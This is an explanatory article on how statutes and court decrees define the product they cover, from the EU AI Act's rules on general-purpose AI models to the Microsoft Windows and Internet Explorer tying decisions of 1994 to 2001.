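# Defining the covered product in software regulation, from Windows to frontier AI models

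## What a covered product is, and why AI models make it hard to define

In software regulation, the covered product is the thing that a statute, court decree or agency rule applies to, as defined in its text. A car or a drug is usually easy to identify. Software is harder, because a seller can join two programs into one, split one program into two, or change a program after the sale. Judges faced this problem in the 1990s, when Microsoft supplied a web browser with its Windows operating system and the US government argued that the browser was a separate product. Legislators faced it again in the 2020s with AI models, which companies sell as downloadable files, remote services and parts of other programs. To define the product, some courts and regulators have asked whether buyers would want to get two items from different sellers. Others have listed products by name, asked which products a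 monopolist would have to control before it could raise prices, or counted the computing operations used to train a model.

### Why a rule needs a unit

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett splits the scope of a rule into four parts: what the rule regulates, who must obey it, where it applies and when. The covered product is the first of these, and duties, exemptions, audits and fines all have to attach to it.

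For example, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers "general-purpose AI models", among other things. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, the term means a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. The definition exempts models that developers use in research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

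The AI Act's duties and fines both attach to the model. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 101 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*) lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is failing to give the Commission access to the model, and neither side can know whether the provider has complied until they agree on which files or services make up "the model".

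An audit also needs a definition of what it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, covers "general-purpose AI models and systems" that are no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition but limits it to models. Including "systems" could determine whether auditors examine an assistant as people use it or only the trained model inside it.

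Many governments have written AI rules without defining the product they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in its dataset do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least. As a result, existing duties mostly fall on businesses that use or distribute AI, which regulators already supervised for other reasons, and seldom on the company that built the model. The paper is a working draft, and its dataset is still changing.

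### The parts of an AI model

A modern language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Its architecture specifies which operations take place, in what order, and how they connect. Its weights are the adjustable numbers used in those operations. During training, the developer runs the network on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule treats a model as covered.

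Anyone who holds the weights and the architecture can run the model, copy it and alter it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep them and sell hosted access, usually through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and receives the model's output, but not the weights.

There are several ways to get a different product out of an existing model:

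- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights and produces a fine-tuned variant.
- An adapter is a small add-on. The original weights stay as they were, and training sets only the new numbers. In the common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter stores the change to a large table of weights as two thin tables, which the computer multiplies together and adds to the original. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is useless without the original model.
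- Distillation trains another model, usually smaller, on the outputs of an existing one. The distilled model has weights of its own, and can reproduce much of the larger model's ability with far less computing.
- A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's messages. The operator can rewrite it in a minute without touching a single weight.
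- Safety filters check what goes into a model or what comes out. Some follow hand-written rules, and others are themselves trained models.

Companies do not use the word "model" consistently. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that providers often sell weights, filters and a system prompt as a bundle and call the whole bundle a model. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level safety filtering. Official texts are little better. The same researchers collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only by its relation to a system. They propose treating the trained parameters and the architecture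 as part of the model rather than the wider system.

The AI Act's preamble lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to bring a model to market, and adds that others may modify or fine-tune a model into new ones (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*). Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act still assumes too simple a chain, from model provider to system provider to user. In practice, they say, developers build models on the outputs of other models and combine several models and services in one product. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose supporters for the project included Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies have an interest in how regulators treat such combinations, but the paper's description of the industry is hard to dispute.

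### One model in five forms

An invented case puts these pieces together. A developer trains a large model, M, and keeps its weights. M then reaches the world in five forms:

1. The developer sells API access to M, so that other companies' software can send it requests.
2. It runs an assistant app on M, with a system prompt and safety filters of its own.
3. It builds M into an office suite, to draft emails and summarise documents inside programs that people may have bought for other reasons.
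4. An insurer that buys API access fine-tunes M on its own claims letters. The result is an adapter, which stays on the developer's computers and works only together with M.
5. The developer trains a smaller model on M's outputs and publishes the smaller model's weights for anyone to download.

How many products are there?

### Two jobs for one word

Lawyers use the word "product" both to say what a rule covers and to identify which goods compete. A legislator worried about a hazard will group together the things that carry it, whoever buys them. A competition authority groups together the goods that buyers would switch between if one became more expensive or worse, even if they are built very differently. A petrol van and an electric van may compete for the same buyers, but an exhaust rule covers only the petrol one. Conversely, a chatbot for schoolchildren and a program that sorts a bank's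 mail may run on the same model weights and share a hidden flaw, though no buyer would replace one with the other.

An example in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how easily people switch from one job to the other. Public authorities want face-recognition systems for two airports, and one vendor offers systems A and B. Both use the same open-source models, went through the same conformity tests, and are equally accurate. System A is faster and has a much higher monthly fee. The officials conclude that A and B are one product, so the vendor should supply A at B's price or sell them B, but the vendor insists that A and B are two products.

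The officials have a good argument about the rule. If the tests and results match, one set of safety evidence may well serve for both systems. The price is a separate matter because it depends on how much the buyer values speed. Speed may be worth nothing at an airport where passengers queue anyway, but another buyer could value it highly, even though the safety evidence would be the same.

Ferrario asks when two systems count as the same for a rule, and he separates sameness over time from sameness at one moment. The AI Act addresses changes over time by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. He finds no comparable test in the Act for two systems that exist side by side. He proposes treating them as the same if they have the same function, the same list of requirements for working properly, and the same measured success in meeting them. This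 makes the comparison easier to inspect, but the result depends heavily on which requirements the vendor wrote into the documentation. In the airport case, it depends on whether speed is on the list.

### What a good legal definition needs

Schuett drew up six requirements for a legal definition, each based on EU or US law or on good drafting practice, and asked whether the term "AI" could meet them. In a revised version of the paper, written after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, he compared the term with three other ways to define scope: by technical approach (how developers make the system), application (what people use it for) and capability (what it can do). The table gives his ratings, where "yes" means the definition meets the requirement.

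| Requirement | Legal origin | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive: leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive: takes in every case that needs it | Effectiveness | No | No | No | No |
| Precise: gives a clear answer in each case | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
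| Understandable: close to ordinary usage, and usable without expertise | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable: easy to check with the information at hand | Good legislative practice | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible: able to survive technical change | Good legislative practice | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett concludes that legislators should leave the word "AI" out of the scope clause and name the risks they want to reduce. He responds to the objection that courts already cope with many vague words in statutes by arguing that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving judges to define it only changes who has to solve the problem. He admits that the ratings are subjective and that a yes or no simplifies them.

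All four approaches fail in the row for under-inclusiveness. Schuett's answer is to combine elements, as in a rule for police use of facial recognition systems trained with a particular method. This makes a rule narrower and more precise, but it does not bring in cases the rule would otherwise miss, because each added condition excludes some cases.

General-purpose models pose a further difficulty because they have no single application, and application is the criterion that scores best on avoiding over-inclusiveness. Schuett recognizes this problem, and for hypothetical systems that match people across most mental tasks he would rely more on capabilities, though he doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a statute. Training compute is attractive here because it is a number, but it is only a proxy for risk, and *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it as an example of how a proxy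 can go wrong.

Sun and colleagues also advise that a non-specialist should be able to tell from the text alone whether something is covered, and that each element of the definition should correspond to a feature someone can observe or document. They recommend that the statute set the outer boundary and leave finer classes to guidance or secondary rules, which officials can update without amending the law. They also recommend defining products by function rather than method, because methods date quickly. This last recommendation makes coverage harder to check. A regulator can look up how a developer trained a model, but has to test the model to find out what it can do, and the results may change with a new system prompt.

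### How a bad definition fails

One kind of failure is a gap, where the company able to prevent a harm has no duty to do so. Meyers and colleagues find one in the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class have no duty to monitor their models after release, report serious incidents, or share incident information with the businesses that build on those models. If an accident happens in a product that runs on such a model and is not high-risk, the model's provider may have little obligation to help.

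A regulator can also leave a gap by acting on the wrong unit. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT in Italy, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosure measures. Sun and colleagues observe that those measures applied to the service, while the data may already have affected the model's weights.

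Overlapping definitions cause the opposite problem by giving two companies the same duty. Suppose a provider must reduce a model's risks and does so partly with output filters. A second company, which has duties for its own service, then adds filters against the same misuse. Both may have to test and document much the same protection. For this reason, Meyers and colleagues accept that it can help to name one main responsible party before release, although they want looser and more widely shared duties afterwards. The duplication could be expensive, since *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models.

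Costs of that size also give companies a reason to design their products around the definition. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", meaning conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create mutated crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which let it avoid the stricter rules for passenger cars.

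Several of their AI examples work the same way. The AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer could avoid this by distilling a large model into a smaller one whose own training stays below the line, unless the rule also counts the computation used to train the large model. A business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it might steer the system with prompts, get much the same effect as retraining, and argue that it had not substantially modified the system. A seller could also present a system for schools, where the Act is strict, as a general-purpose model that happens to suit schools.

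These are predictions. Yew and colleagues note that, when they wrote, there was little documented evidence of such conduct and courts had yet to interpret the Act. But companies have tried to redraw product boundaries in their defence. When privacy regulators pursued Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service on up to three billion images, the company argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but had to stop in the EU, Canada and Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this outcome mainly to differences in privacy law.

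Widening the definition would close some of these routes. Yew and colleagues mention a proposal by earlier writers to rename the AI Act the "Software Act" and extend it to traditional programs that follow fixed rules, but suspect it would lack public support. The proposal would also fail Schuett's test for over-inclusiveness, because the law would then cover many ordinary programs it wasn't written for.

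## Windows and its browser, 1984 to 1998: separate demand against integration

American antitrust courts were deciding whether a seller was offering one product or two long before anyone sold a web browser, because of the law on tying. A company ties two products when it will sell one only to buyers who also take the other, and a company with enough market power can break the law by doing so. Tying requires two products, so a court must first decide whether there are two. The leading case on this question involved a hospital, and it became central to the dispute over Windows in the 1990s.

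### The hospital case

In July 1977 Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist, applied to join the medical staff of East Jefferson Hospital in Louisiana. The hospital's board turned him down because it had an exclusive contract with a firm of anesthesiologists. Every surgery patient at the hospital had to use that firm. Hyde sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that the hospital was tying anesthesia to the use of its operating rooms. The hospital argued that it sold a single product, a "functionally integrated package of services".

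The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Jefferson Parish Hospital Dist. No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984). Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the number of products depends on "the character of the demand for the two items" and not on how the items work together. Under this separate-demand test, anesthesia is a separate product if enough people want to buy it separately from the hospital's other services to make it efficient to offer it that way. It is enough that patients want to choose their own anesthesiologist for surgery at the hospital, even if nobody wants anesthesia without surgery. There was good evidence that patients wanted this choice. The hospital billed for anesthesia separately, patients and surgeons often asked for particular anesthesiologists, and other hospitals often let them choose.

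The hospital therefore sold two products, but it still won the case. The U.S. Supreme Court would condemn tying only where it forced people into purchases they would not otherwise have made. A patient who cannot judge the quality of anesthesia, for example, has no preference between certified anesthesiologists, even without an exclusive contract. Courts could therefore find two products in many harmless arrangements under the separate-demand test without condemning them, because the plaintiff still had to prove market power and forced purchases.

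In 1992 the Supreme Court applied the same test to photocopiers in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* and treated spare parts and repair service as separate products.

### A list of products with an exception

On July 15, 1994, the US government sued Microsoft over its contracts for licensing operating systems to computer manufacturers. An operating system is the software that runs a computer and supports other programs. Microsoft's MS-DOS, which people operated by typing commands, made up about 79% of the operating systems sold to PC manufacturers in 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994). Windows 3.11 was a graphical layer that ran on MS-DOS or a close substitute. Under Microsoft's "per processor" licences, a manufacturer paid for every computer it sold with a particular chip, including those that ran a rival's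 operating system. Microsoft settled the day it was sued, and the court made the settlement binding in 1995.

The result was a consent decree, which is a court order whose terms the two sides have negotiated. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, "Covered Product(s)" means "the binary code of" the items on a list. Binary code is the form of a program that a processor runs. The list consists of:

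- MS-DOS 6.22, Windows 3.11 and Windows for Workgroups 3.11;
- earlier versions of those products;
- the product "code-named 'Chicago'", which Microsoft released as Windows 95;
- successor versions, and products that Microsoft marketed as replacements.

The definition excludes Windows NT Advanced Server, Windows NT Workstation and its successors, and versions that Microsoft substantially modified for a particular final customer.

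The decree listed products by name as a proxy for market power. The Department of Justice explained that the definition covered every Microsoft PC operating system with a substantial degree of market power, and that neither version of Windows NT had a significant share of any market at the time. Because the decree named the products, nobody had to measure market power again in each dispute about coverage. It also fixed a 1994 judgement about market power for the decree's full 78 months.

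The drafters expected Microsoft to keep changing its software, so they included successors and replacements in the definition. Because Microsoft might merge its product lines, a successor to Windows 3.11 would be covered even if it could also be described as a successor to Windows NT. This part of the definition relied partly on Microsoft's marketing, which was easy to document but under Microsoft's control.

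A list like this can settle whether Windows 95 is a covered product, but not whether a web browser that Microsoft adds to it is part of that product or a separate one supplied with it. That depended on section IV(E), the clause against tying. It barred Microsoft from making a licence for a covered product conditional on the manufacturer licensing any other covered product, operating system or "other product". It added in brackets that this should not "be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products". The decree defined neither "other product" nor "integrated products".

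In the negotiations, Microsoft first claimed a right to keep developing integrated products that "provide technological benefits to end users". It then withdrew the quoted words, and later explained that it had wanted to avoid "vague or subjective criteria". It assured the government that the change had no substantive effect.

The number of products mattered far more under the clause than in the hospital case. Even after showing two products, Hyde had to show market power and forced purchases. Under the decree, a licence that required a manufacturer to take an "other product" was a violation, with no further inquiry into harm.

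### The hidden icon

Microsoft released the first version of its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95 in July 1995. Microsoft's licences required manufacturers to install the whole package and forbade them to remove any feature. The first three versions of the browser came on the Windows 95 master disk. Version 4 first came on a separate CD-ROM that manufacturers did not have to install, but Microsoft planned to make it compulsory from February 1998.

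The government regarded this as a tie. It was also concerned about competition among operating systems. A browser that ran on many of them could serve as a base for other programs, so people would have less reason to care which operating system they had, and Microsoft's hold on the market might weaken. The government asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt of the decree and fine it $1 million a day.

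In December 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson decided that the clause was too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt. But he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped Microsoft from requiring manufacturers to license and install its browser as a condition of licensing Windows 95. He described what manufacturers could refuse as the "software code" that Microsoft distributed separately at retail as Internet Explorer 3.0.

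This description soon caused problems. Microsoft said that Windows 95 would not work without the code, and the government called that claim "greatly overblown". A Microsoft executive testified that the company distributed no retail product called Internet Explorer 3.0.

The two sides then agreed that Microsoft would comply with the order by giving manufacturers two options. They could run the Add/Remove Programs utility on Internet Explorer 3, or they could remove its icon from the desktop and the Start menu and mark the file IEXPLORE.EXE as "hidden". Both options left the browser's code on the computer, where it still provided other functions to Windows and could still browse the web. A programmer could call it up with four lines of code, and so could an application that contained those lines, such as the personal finance program Quicken.

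The appeals judges later said that this remedy fitted badly with a complaint about tying, because a tie is still a tie if the buyer can throw away or hide the unwanted product. However, hiding software is similar to ordinary deletion. When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes only its directory entry and leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them, but most people would still say the file was deleted. Whether Internet Explorer was "gone" after a manufacturer hid it depends on whether the product is the code or what a user can do with it, and the two sides had obeyed the order without settling that question.

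### Two fixed points

On June 23, 1998, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit reversed the injunction on two grounds. The first was procedural, since the trial court had not notified Microsoft that it was considering a preliminary injunction. The second, the meaning of the decree, is why people still read the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998).

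Judge Williams, writing for himself and Judge Randolph, treated the decree as a contract and asked what the parties had intended. He traced the anti-tying clause to a complaint made to the European competition authorities in 1993 by Novell, which sold DR-DOS, a competitor to MS-DOS. Microsoft had almost all of the market for graphical interfaces that ran on DOS, and Novell complained that Microsoft's licence terms gave manufacturers a financial reason to take MS-DOS together with Windows 3.11. The decree therefore had to forbid a tie between those two products.

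Any correct reading of the decree also had to permit Windows 95, which the decree listed as a single covered product even though it combined an operating system with a graphical interface.

This method depends on Novell's complaint being the source of the clause. The Department of Justice publicly described the clause slightly differently in 1994, as one of several measures to prevent practices that Microsoft had not yet used. The two accounts are compatible if the practice Novell complained of was only an indirect tie, carried out through pricing, and the clause was meant to stop direct ties too.

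The government argued that an item was an "other product" if Microsoft treated it as a distinct commercial product and it was also a separate product under antitrust law. Microsoft offered Internet Explorer separately to users, advertised it, tracked its share of a "browser market" and made versions for other operating systems. To show that the browser was a separate product under antitrust law, the government relied on the hospital case and the demand for browsers from other sellers.

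The judges found this evidence weak. They thought the Internet Explorer that a user installed could just as well be an upgrade to Windows, as even the rival browser company Netscape had called it. The separate CD-ROM proved nothing, since a single program may come on several disks. The main problem was that the government's reading would have banned Windows 95, which the decree expressly allowed. Windows 95 combined the functions of MS-DOS and Windows 3.11, which Microsoft had sold separately. The government's reading also made the "integrated products" exception pointless, because it protected only products that the ban would not have reached anyway.

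Microsoft's reading failed for the opposite reason. Under it, any feature added to an operating system made an integrated product, unless Microsoft also licensed that feature to manufacturers separately. Even putting two disks in the same box would have counted as integration. Microsoft could then have forced MS-DOS on everyone who wanted Windows 3.11, as long as it stopped licensing MS-DOS separately, and Novell would have gained nothing from the settlement.

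Both readings made the answer depend on whether Microsoft also sold the extra item separately, and the judges saw no economic sense in this. A monopolist that forces every Windows customer to take its browser has little reason to sell the browser separately, because hardly any customers are left for it. Selling it separately may even help competition, because a new company with an operating system but no browser could tell its customers to buy Microsoft's.

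### Why the same function did not make the same product

The government said Internet Explorer was a product because of its "browser functionality", meaning what it did for the user. On this view, the browsing feature inside Windows 95 was the same product as Microsoft's version of Internet Explorer for another operating system.

The D.C. Circuit majority did not accept shared function as sufficient proof that two products are equivalent. That test gave the wrong answer for Windows 95, as explained above, and did not account for which programs buyers could use. Someone whose computer runs Windows cannot replace a Windows program with one written for a different system, even if both do the same job, so the judges doubted that the two met the same demand. They still accepted that it may be right to treat two products as equivalent if they have the same function and meet the same demand. They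 also suggested that function might serve as an initial screen for identifying products, which the exception for integrated products could then override.

Their point about demand was open to challenge. In the separate antitrust case that followed, Judge Jackson found in 1999 that many companies wanted a single browser on all their computers, whatever the operating system, because it cut the cost of training staff. For such a company, a browser's versions for different operating systems may well be one product.

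### The integrated-product test

The majority rejected both readings and defined an integrated product as one that combines functions in a way that gives "advantages unavailable if the functionalities are bought separately" and put together by the buyer. The buyer can be either a computer manufacturer or an end user. It does not matter whether the seller also markets the functions separately.

The first of the test's two parts requires that buyers could not make the combination themselves. Disks for MS-DOS and Windows 3.11 sold in one box would fail, because anyone could buy both and install them. Windows 95 passes because much of the same code produces both the operating system and the graphical interface. If Microsoft split that code between two disks, each would hold a disabled copy of Windows 95, and a buyer who installed both would be repairing one product rather than combining two.

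Second, the combination must be better in some respect than what buyers could put together. Merely "bolting" two products together does not meet this test. The judges gave the example of a Windows 95 rigged to crash if someone deleted IEXPLORE.EXE. The term came from a 1978 case about IBM, in which a court said it would plainly be illegal for IBM to bolt a data storage module into a disk drive and sell the two for one price. Mixing the code of two programs is not enough to meet the test either, and the majority also counted mixing for an anticompetitive purpose, or for no purpose, as bolting.

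The two parts seem to conflict, because if buyers cannot combine the functions, a court has no buyer-combined version to compare with the seller's. The majority instead compared the seller's version with the stand-alone products. For Windows 95, that meant asking whether the integrated design had benefits over MS-DOS with Windows 3.11 installed on top.

The judges said that courts' review of these benefits had to be "narrow and deferential", and that the seller needed only a "plausible claim" that the integration brought some advantage. The integration did not have to be an improvement overall, or better than rival products. The judges worried that courts have limited competence to assess software design and that mistakes would do harm. They quoted a 1976 appeals decision in a computer hardware case, which limited violations to designs made for the purpose of tying rather than for a technical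 benefit.

The judges thought, on the limited evidence before them, that Windows 95 with Internet Explorer passed the test. Other programs could display web content without starting a separate browser. The component of Internet Explorer that displayed web pages also did jobs unrelated to the web, and version 4 let users customise the Start menu and see small previews of their files.

The part about what buyers can do was harder, because manufacturers were installing version 4 themselves from a CD-ROM. The majority replied that the combination happens when someone designs code that joins the two functions, not when someone inserts the disk, and that only Microsoft could design that code without absurd inefficiency. The judges also said that the four lines of code that called up the browser were not a separate Internet Explorer, and compared them to a key for opening it.

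### Judge Wald's alternative

Judge Patricia Wald agreed with most of the decision but not with its reading of the decree. She thought that reading gave Microsoft "too safe a harbor" and that the trial court should hear more evidence about what the parties had meant.

She offered another possible reading, closer to the hospital case, in which a court would weigh the benefits to consumers of joining the products, which she called "synergies", against evidence that a real market exists for each product separately. The stronger that evidence, the larger the benefits Microsoft would have to show. Windows 95 included a simple calculator, for instance. The benefits of building it in might be small, but so was the demand for such calculators from other sellers, so Microsoft could include it without much justification. A browser would need more justification if there turned out to be a substantial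 market for browsers on their own.

Wald's approach explains why selling shoes in pairs isn't unlawful tying. Some people would buy only a left shoe, but the benefits of pairs clearly outweigh that tiny separate market. It also explains why surgery and anesthesia counted as separate products in 1984. There was a substantial market for anesthesiologists, and the hospital could get most of the benefits of the package by setting standards for them. Her reading also fits both fixed points in the decree. Selling MS-DOS and Windows 3.11 in one package would have saved some costs, but Novell's sales showed that people wanted a choice of operating system underneath Windows. The gains from combining the two in Windows 95 were much greater.

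For the browser, she would have looked at whether other operating system makers also required a particular browser, whether Microsoft's conduct reflected a separate browser market, and whether rival browser companies existed.

Wald also questioned how the majority had defined Internet Explorer. It counted all the code that came with the browser as Internet Explorer, including code that improved Windows, and then concluded that the browser and Windows could not exist separately. She suggested that a typical user thinks of Internet Explorer as a way to reach the internet and doesn't care which files do it. Some of the shared code might belong to the operating system. Installing a word processor might also update system files, and removing it might damage those files, but this would not make the whole word processor part of Windows.

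The readings compare as follows on the decree's two fixed points and on the browser:

| Reading | MS-DOS with Windows 3.11 (the decree must forbid it) | Windows 95 (the decree must allow it) | Windows 95 with Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Forbids | Forbids, unless Microsoft stops selling MS-DOS separately | Forbids |
| Microsoft | Allows, if Microsoft does not license MS-DOS separately to manufacturers | Allows | Allows, if Microsoft does not license the browser separately to manufacturers |
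| D.C. Circuit majority | Forbids | Allows | Probably allows |
| Judge Wald | Forbids | Allows | Depends on further evidence |

### Whether any integration could fail

Wald mainly objected that almost anything would pass the majority's test. Microsoft knew its own code better than anyone, and she doubted it would ever fail to find some technical advantage in adding a program it wanted to include. She expected that Microsoft could add word processors, spreadsheets and financial software to Windows on the same basis.

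She gave the example of Microsoft patenting a computer mouse with a modestly useful feature, designing Windows to work best with it, and making manufacturers buy both. Microsoft could then claim an integrated product, because the mouse and Windows are designed for each other and provide their full functions only together. The majority answered that Microsoft would have to show that the package worked better when Microsoft combined it than when a manufacturer did, not just that the mouse worked better with Windows than other mice did. It added that a physical object makes it easier to identify the act of combination, and that Windows with a different mouse is still recognisably Windows.

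This reply works for mice because a manufacturer can plug one in. It helps much less with software, because the majority had treated writing the code as the act of combination. Buyers of commercial software almost never write its code, so once a seller has merged two programs, the requirement that buyers could not have made the combination is nearly always met. The seller then needs only a plausible claim that the result is better in some respect. The test still excludes two disks in a box and a program rigged to crash. But it leaves the answer largely to Microsoft's engineers, even though the majority had criticised both sides for letting Microsoft's marketing decide the question.

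The majority argued that the alternative would make judges design computers. It did not see how a court could measure a design's benefits or weigh them against the strength of a separate market, which is a different kind of thing. It noted that the hospital and photocopier cases had treated markets as either distinct or not, with no sliding scale. It added that sales figures would not exist when a new product came out, and that if the combined product later drove separate products from the market, this might reflect either its quality or the harm the government feared.

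The judges also argued that Wald's test looked backwards. Integration joins things that used to be separate, so there will nearly always be evidence of separate markets at the start. Spelling checkers were once separate from many word processors, and few people would now want courts to have kept them apart. Wald accepted that technology can change what counts as a product. Her example was the digital camera, which needs no film in the usual sense, even though cameras and film are a standard example of two products. But she thought courts could use consumer surveys and expert witnesses to tell at least whether a design's benefits were minimal, significant or great. Courts judge that kind of technical evidence in other cases, and her proposal would require less of them than the majority implied.

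Sidak (2001), in *An Antitrust Rule for Software Integration*, defended the majority's rule and wanted it to govern software ties in general. He disclosed that he had been a consultant to Microsoft. He argued that courts developed the law of tying for industries in which adding a second product costs real money. Adding a browser to each copy of Windows costs almost nothing, and Microsoft charged nothing extra for it. In fast-changing markets, he would have courts first ask whether consumers could plausibly benefit, either because the products are cheaper to supply together or because people value them more together. Courts would then ask whether the integration would probably preserve a monopoly by weakening competition from the added product, and whether consumers would lose more from this than they gained. That last step closely resembles the weighing of benefits that the majority had refused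 to do, though Sidak places it only at the end.

The 1998 ruling was also narrower than the argument about it suggests. The judges were interpreting one clause in one decree, on an incomplete record, and they left open whether their test suited antitrust law generally. Both sides agreed the decree did not prevent a separate antitrust suit, and the government had already filed one. In April 2000, Judge Jackson declined to apply the 1998 test in that case because he thought it conflicted with the hospital and photocopier decisions. In 2001 the appeals court took an approach that differed from both the 1998 test and Jackson's.

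## Windows after 2001: rule of reason, named lists and the seller's own definition

Judge Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally protected its operating system monopoly and illegally tied its browser to Windows. Seven judges of the D.C. Circuit heard Microsoft's appeal together, including Williams and Randolph, the two judges behind the 1998 integrated-product test. In a unanimous, unsigned opinion on June 28, 2001, they upheld much of the monopoly ruling, threw out Jackson's order to split the company in two, and sent the tying claim back to the trial court under a different legal standard.

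### Why separate demand was a poor guide

Jackson had applied the per se rule, under which a court condemns a practice without weighing its actual harm against its benefits. For tying, the plaintiff must show that two products exist, that the seller has market power in the first, that buyers must take the second from the same seller, and that the tie affects a substantial volume of trade. Courts applying this rule must therefore rely heavily on the separate-demand test from the hospital case to protect harmless bundles.

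The appeals judges explained why separate demand is usually a good test of whether a bundle brings a net benefit. If choosing took no time or money, people would always prefer to choose, and shops would sell computer keyboards, screens, processors and disk drives separately. But buying things together saves time and money, so sellers offer them separately only when enough buyers value the choice more than the savings. Separate demand is therefore a rough sign that a bundle brings little net benefit. Bundling by sellers without market power is a second sign. They bundle only when the savings exceed the value customers place on choice, so if all of them bundle two items, the items are probably one product.

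This evidence suggested that Windows and the browser were two products. Microsoft did not dispute that many customers wanted other browsers. All the major operating system companies included a browser, but Microsoft's rivals either sold a version without one or let computer manufacturers or users leave it out or uninstall it. Microsoft replied that none of them had built browsing as deeply into an operating system as it had.

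The judges thought this was a fair objection to the test, although they did not accept Microsoft's claims about the benefits of its design. Like the 1998 majority, they thought evidence of separate demand was backward-looking, and they added that evidence of what other sellers do comes from companies that may not have integrated anything. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the integrated product is better. The problem is worst for the first company to combine two functions. If a car maker with market power were the first to build starter motors into its cars, there would still be a market for separate starter motors. A court would find two products and might condemn the tie, even if nearly every driver would soon prefer the new car.

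The judges also described a product boundary that moved twice. IBM's first disk drives, sold in 1956, had built-in disks. Customers soon needed more storage than the disks could hold, so IBM made the disks removable, and other companies began to sell them. As disks improved, IBM built them in again, and a maker of removable disks sued. A federal court ruled in 1978 that the disks and the drive were one product because customers wanted access to all their data at once, though the answer might well have been different a few years earlier.

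Another argument applied specifically to platforms, meaning software that other programs run on. If every copy of Windows includes the browser's functions, developers can rely on them and leave them out of their own programs. Computer manufacturers could install those functions instead, but if one large manufacturer didn't, developers might have to supply them with every copy of their software. The judges thought this argument could justify including the functions that other programs use, but not necessarily a whole browser. It was also a much better argument for selling everything at one price than for preventing customers from removing part of it.

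The D.C. Circuit concluded that the rule of reason should govern ties involving platform software. Under this standard, the plaintiff must prove that the conduct harmed competition, the defendant can show benefits, and the court decides whether the harm outweighs them. The number of products still determines whether there is a tie, but finding two products no longer comes close to deciding the case. The court limited its ruling to platform software to which the seller adds complementary functions. It also distanced itself from the 1998 decision, saying that it did not fit prevailing antitrust law to the extent that it denied that courts could evaluate high-tech product design at all.

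The plaintiffs had argued for three years that the browser was a separate product, but they had not established what a browser was or why other products could not replace it. Their claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market failed for this reason. The judges also ruled that, in arguing the tying claim under the new standard, the plaintiffs could not rely on any theory of harm that depended on a precise definition of browsers. The Department of Justice dropped the tying claim in September 2001, so the court never weighed the tie under that standard.

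### Mixed code

The judges did rule on how Microsoft had built the browser into Windows, but under a different part of antitrust law, which forbids a monopolist from protecting its monopoly by excluding rivals. A court can apply that rule to a design without deciding whether the result is one product or two.

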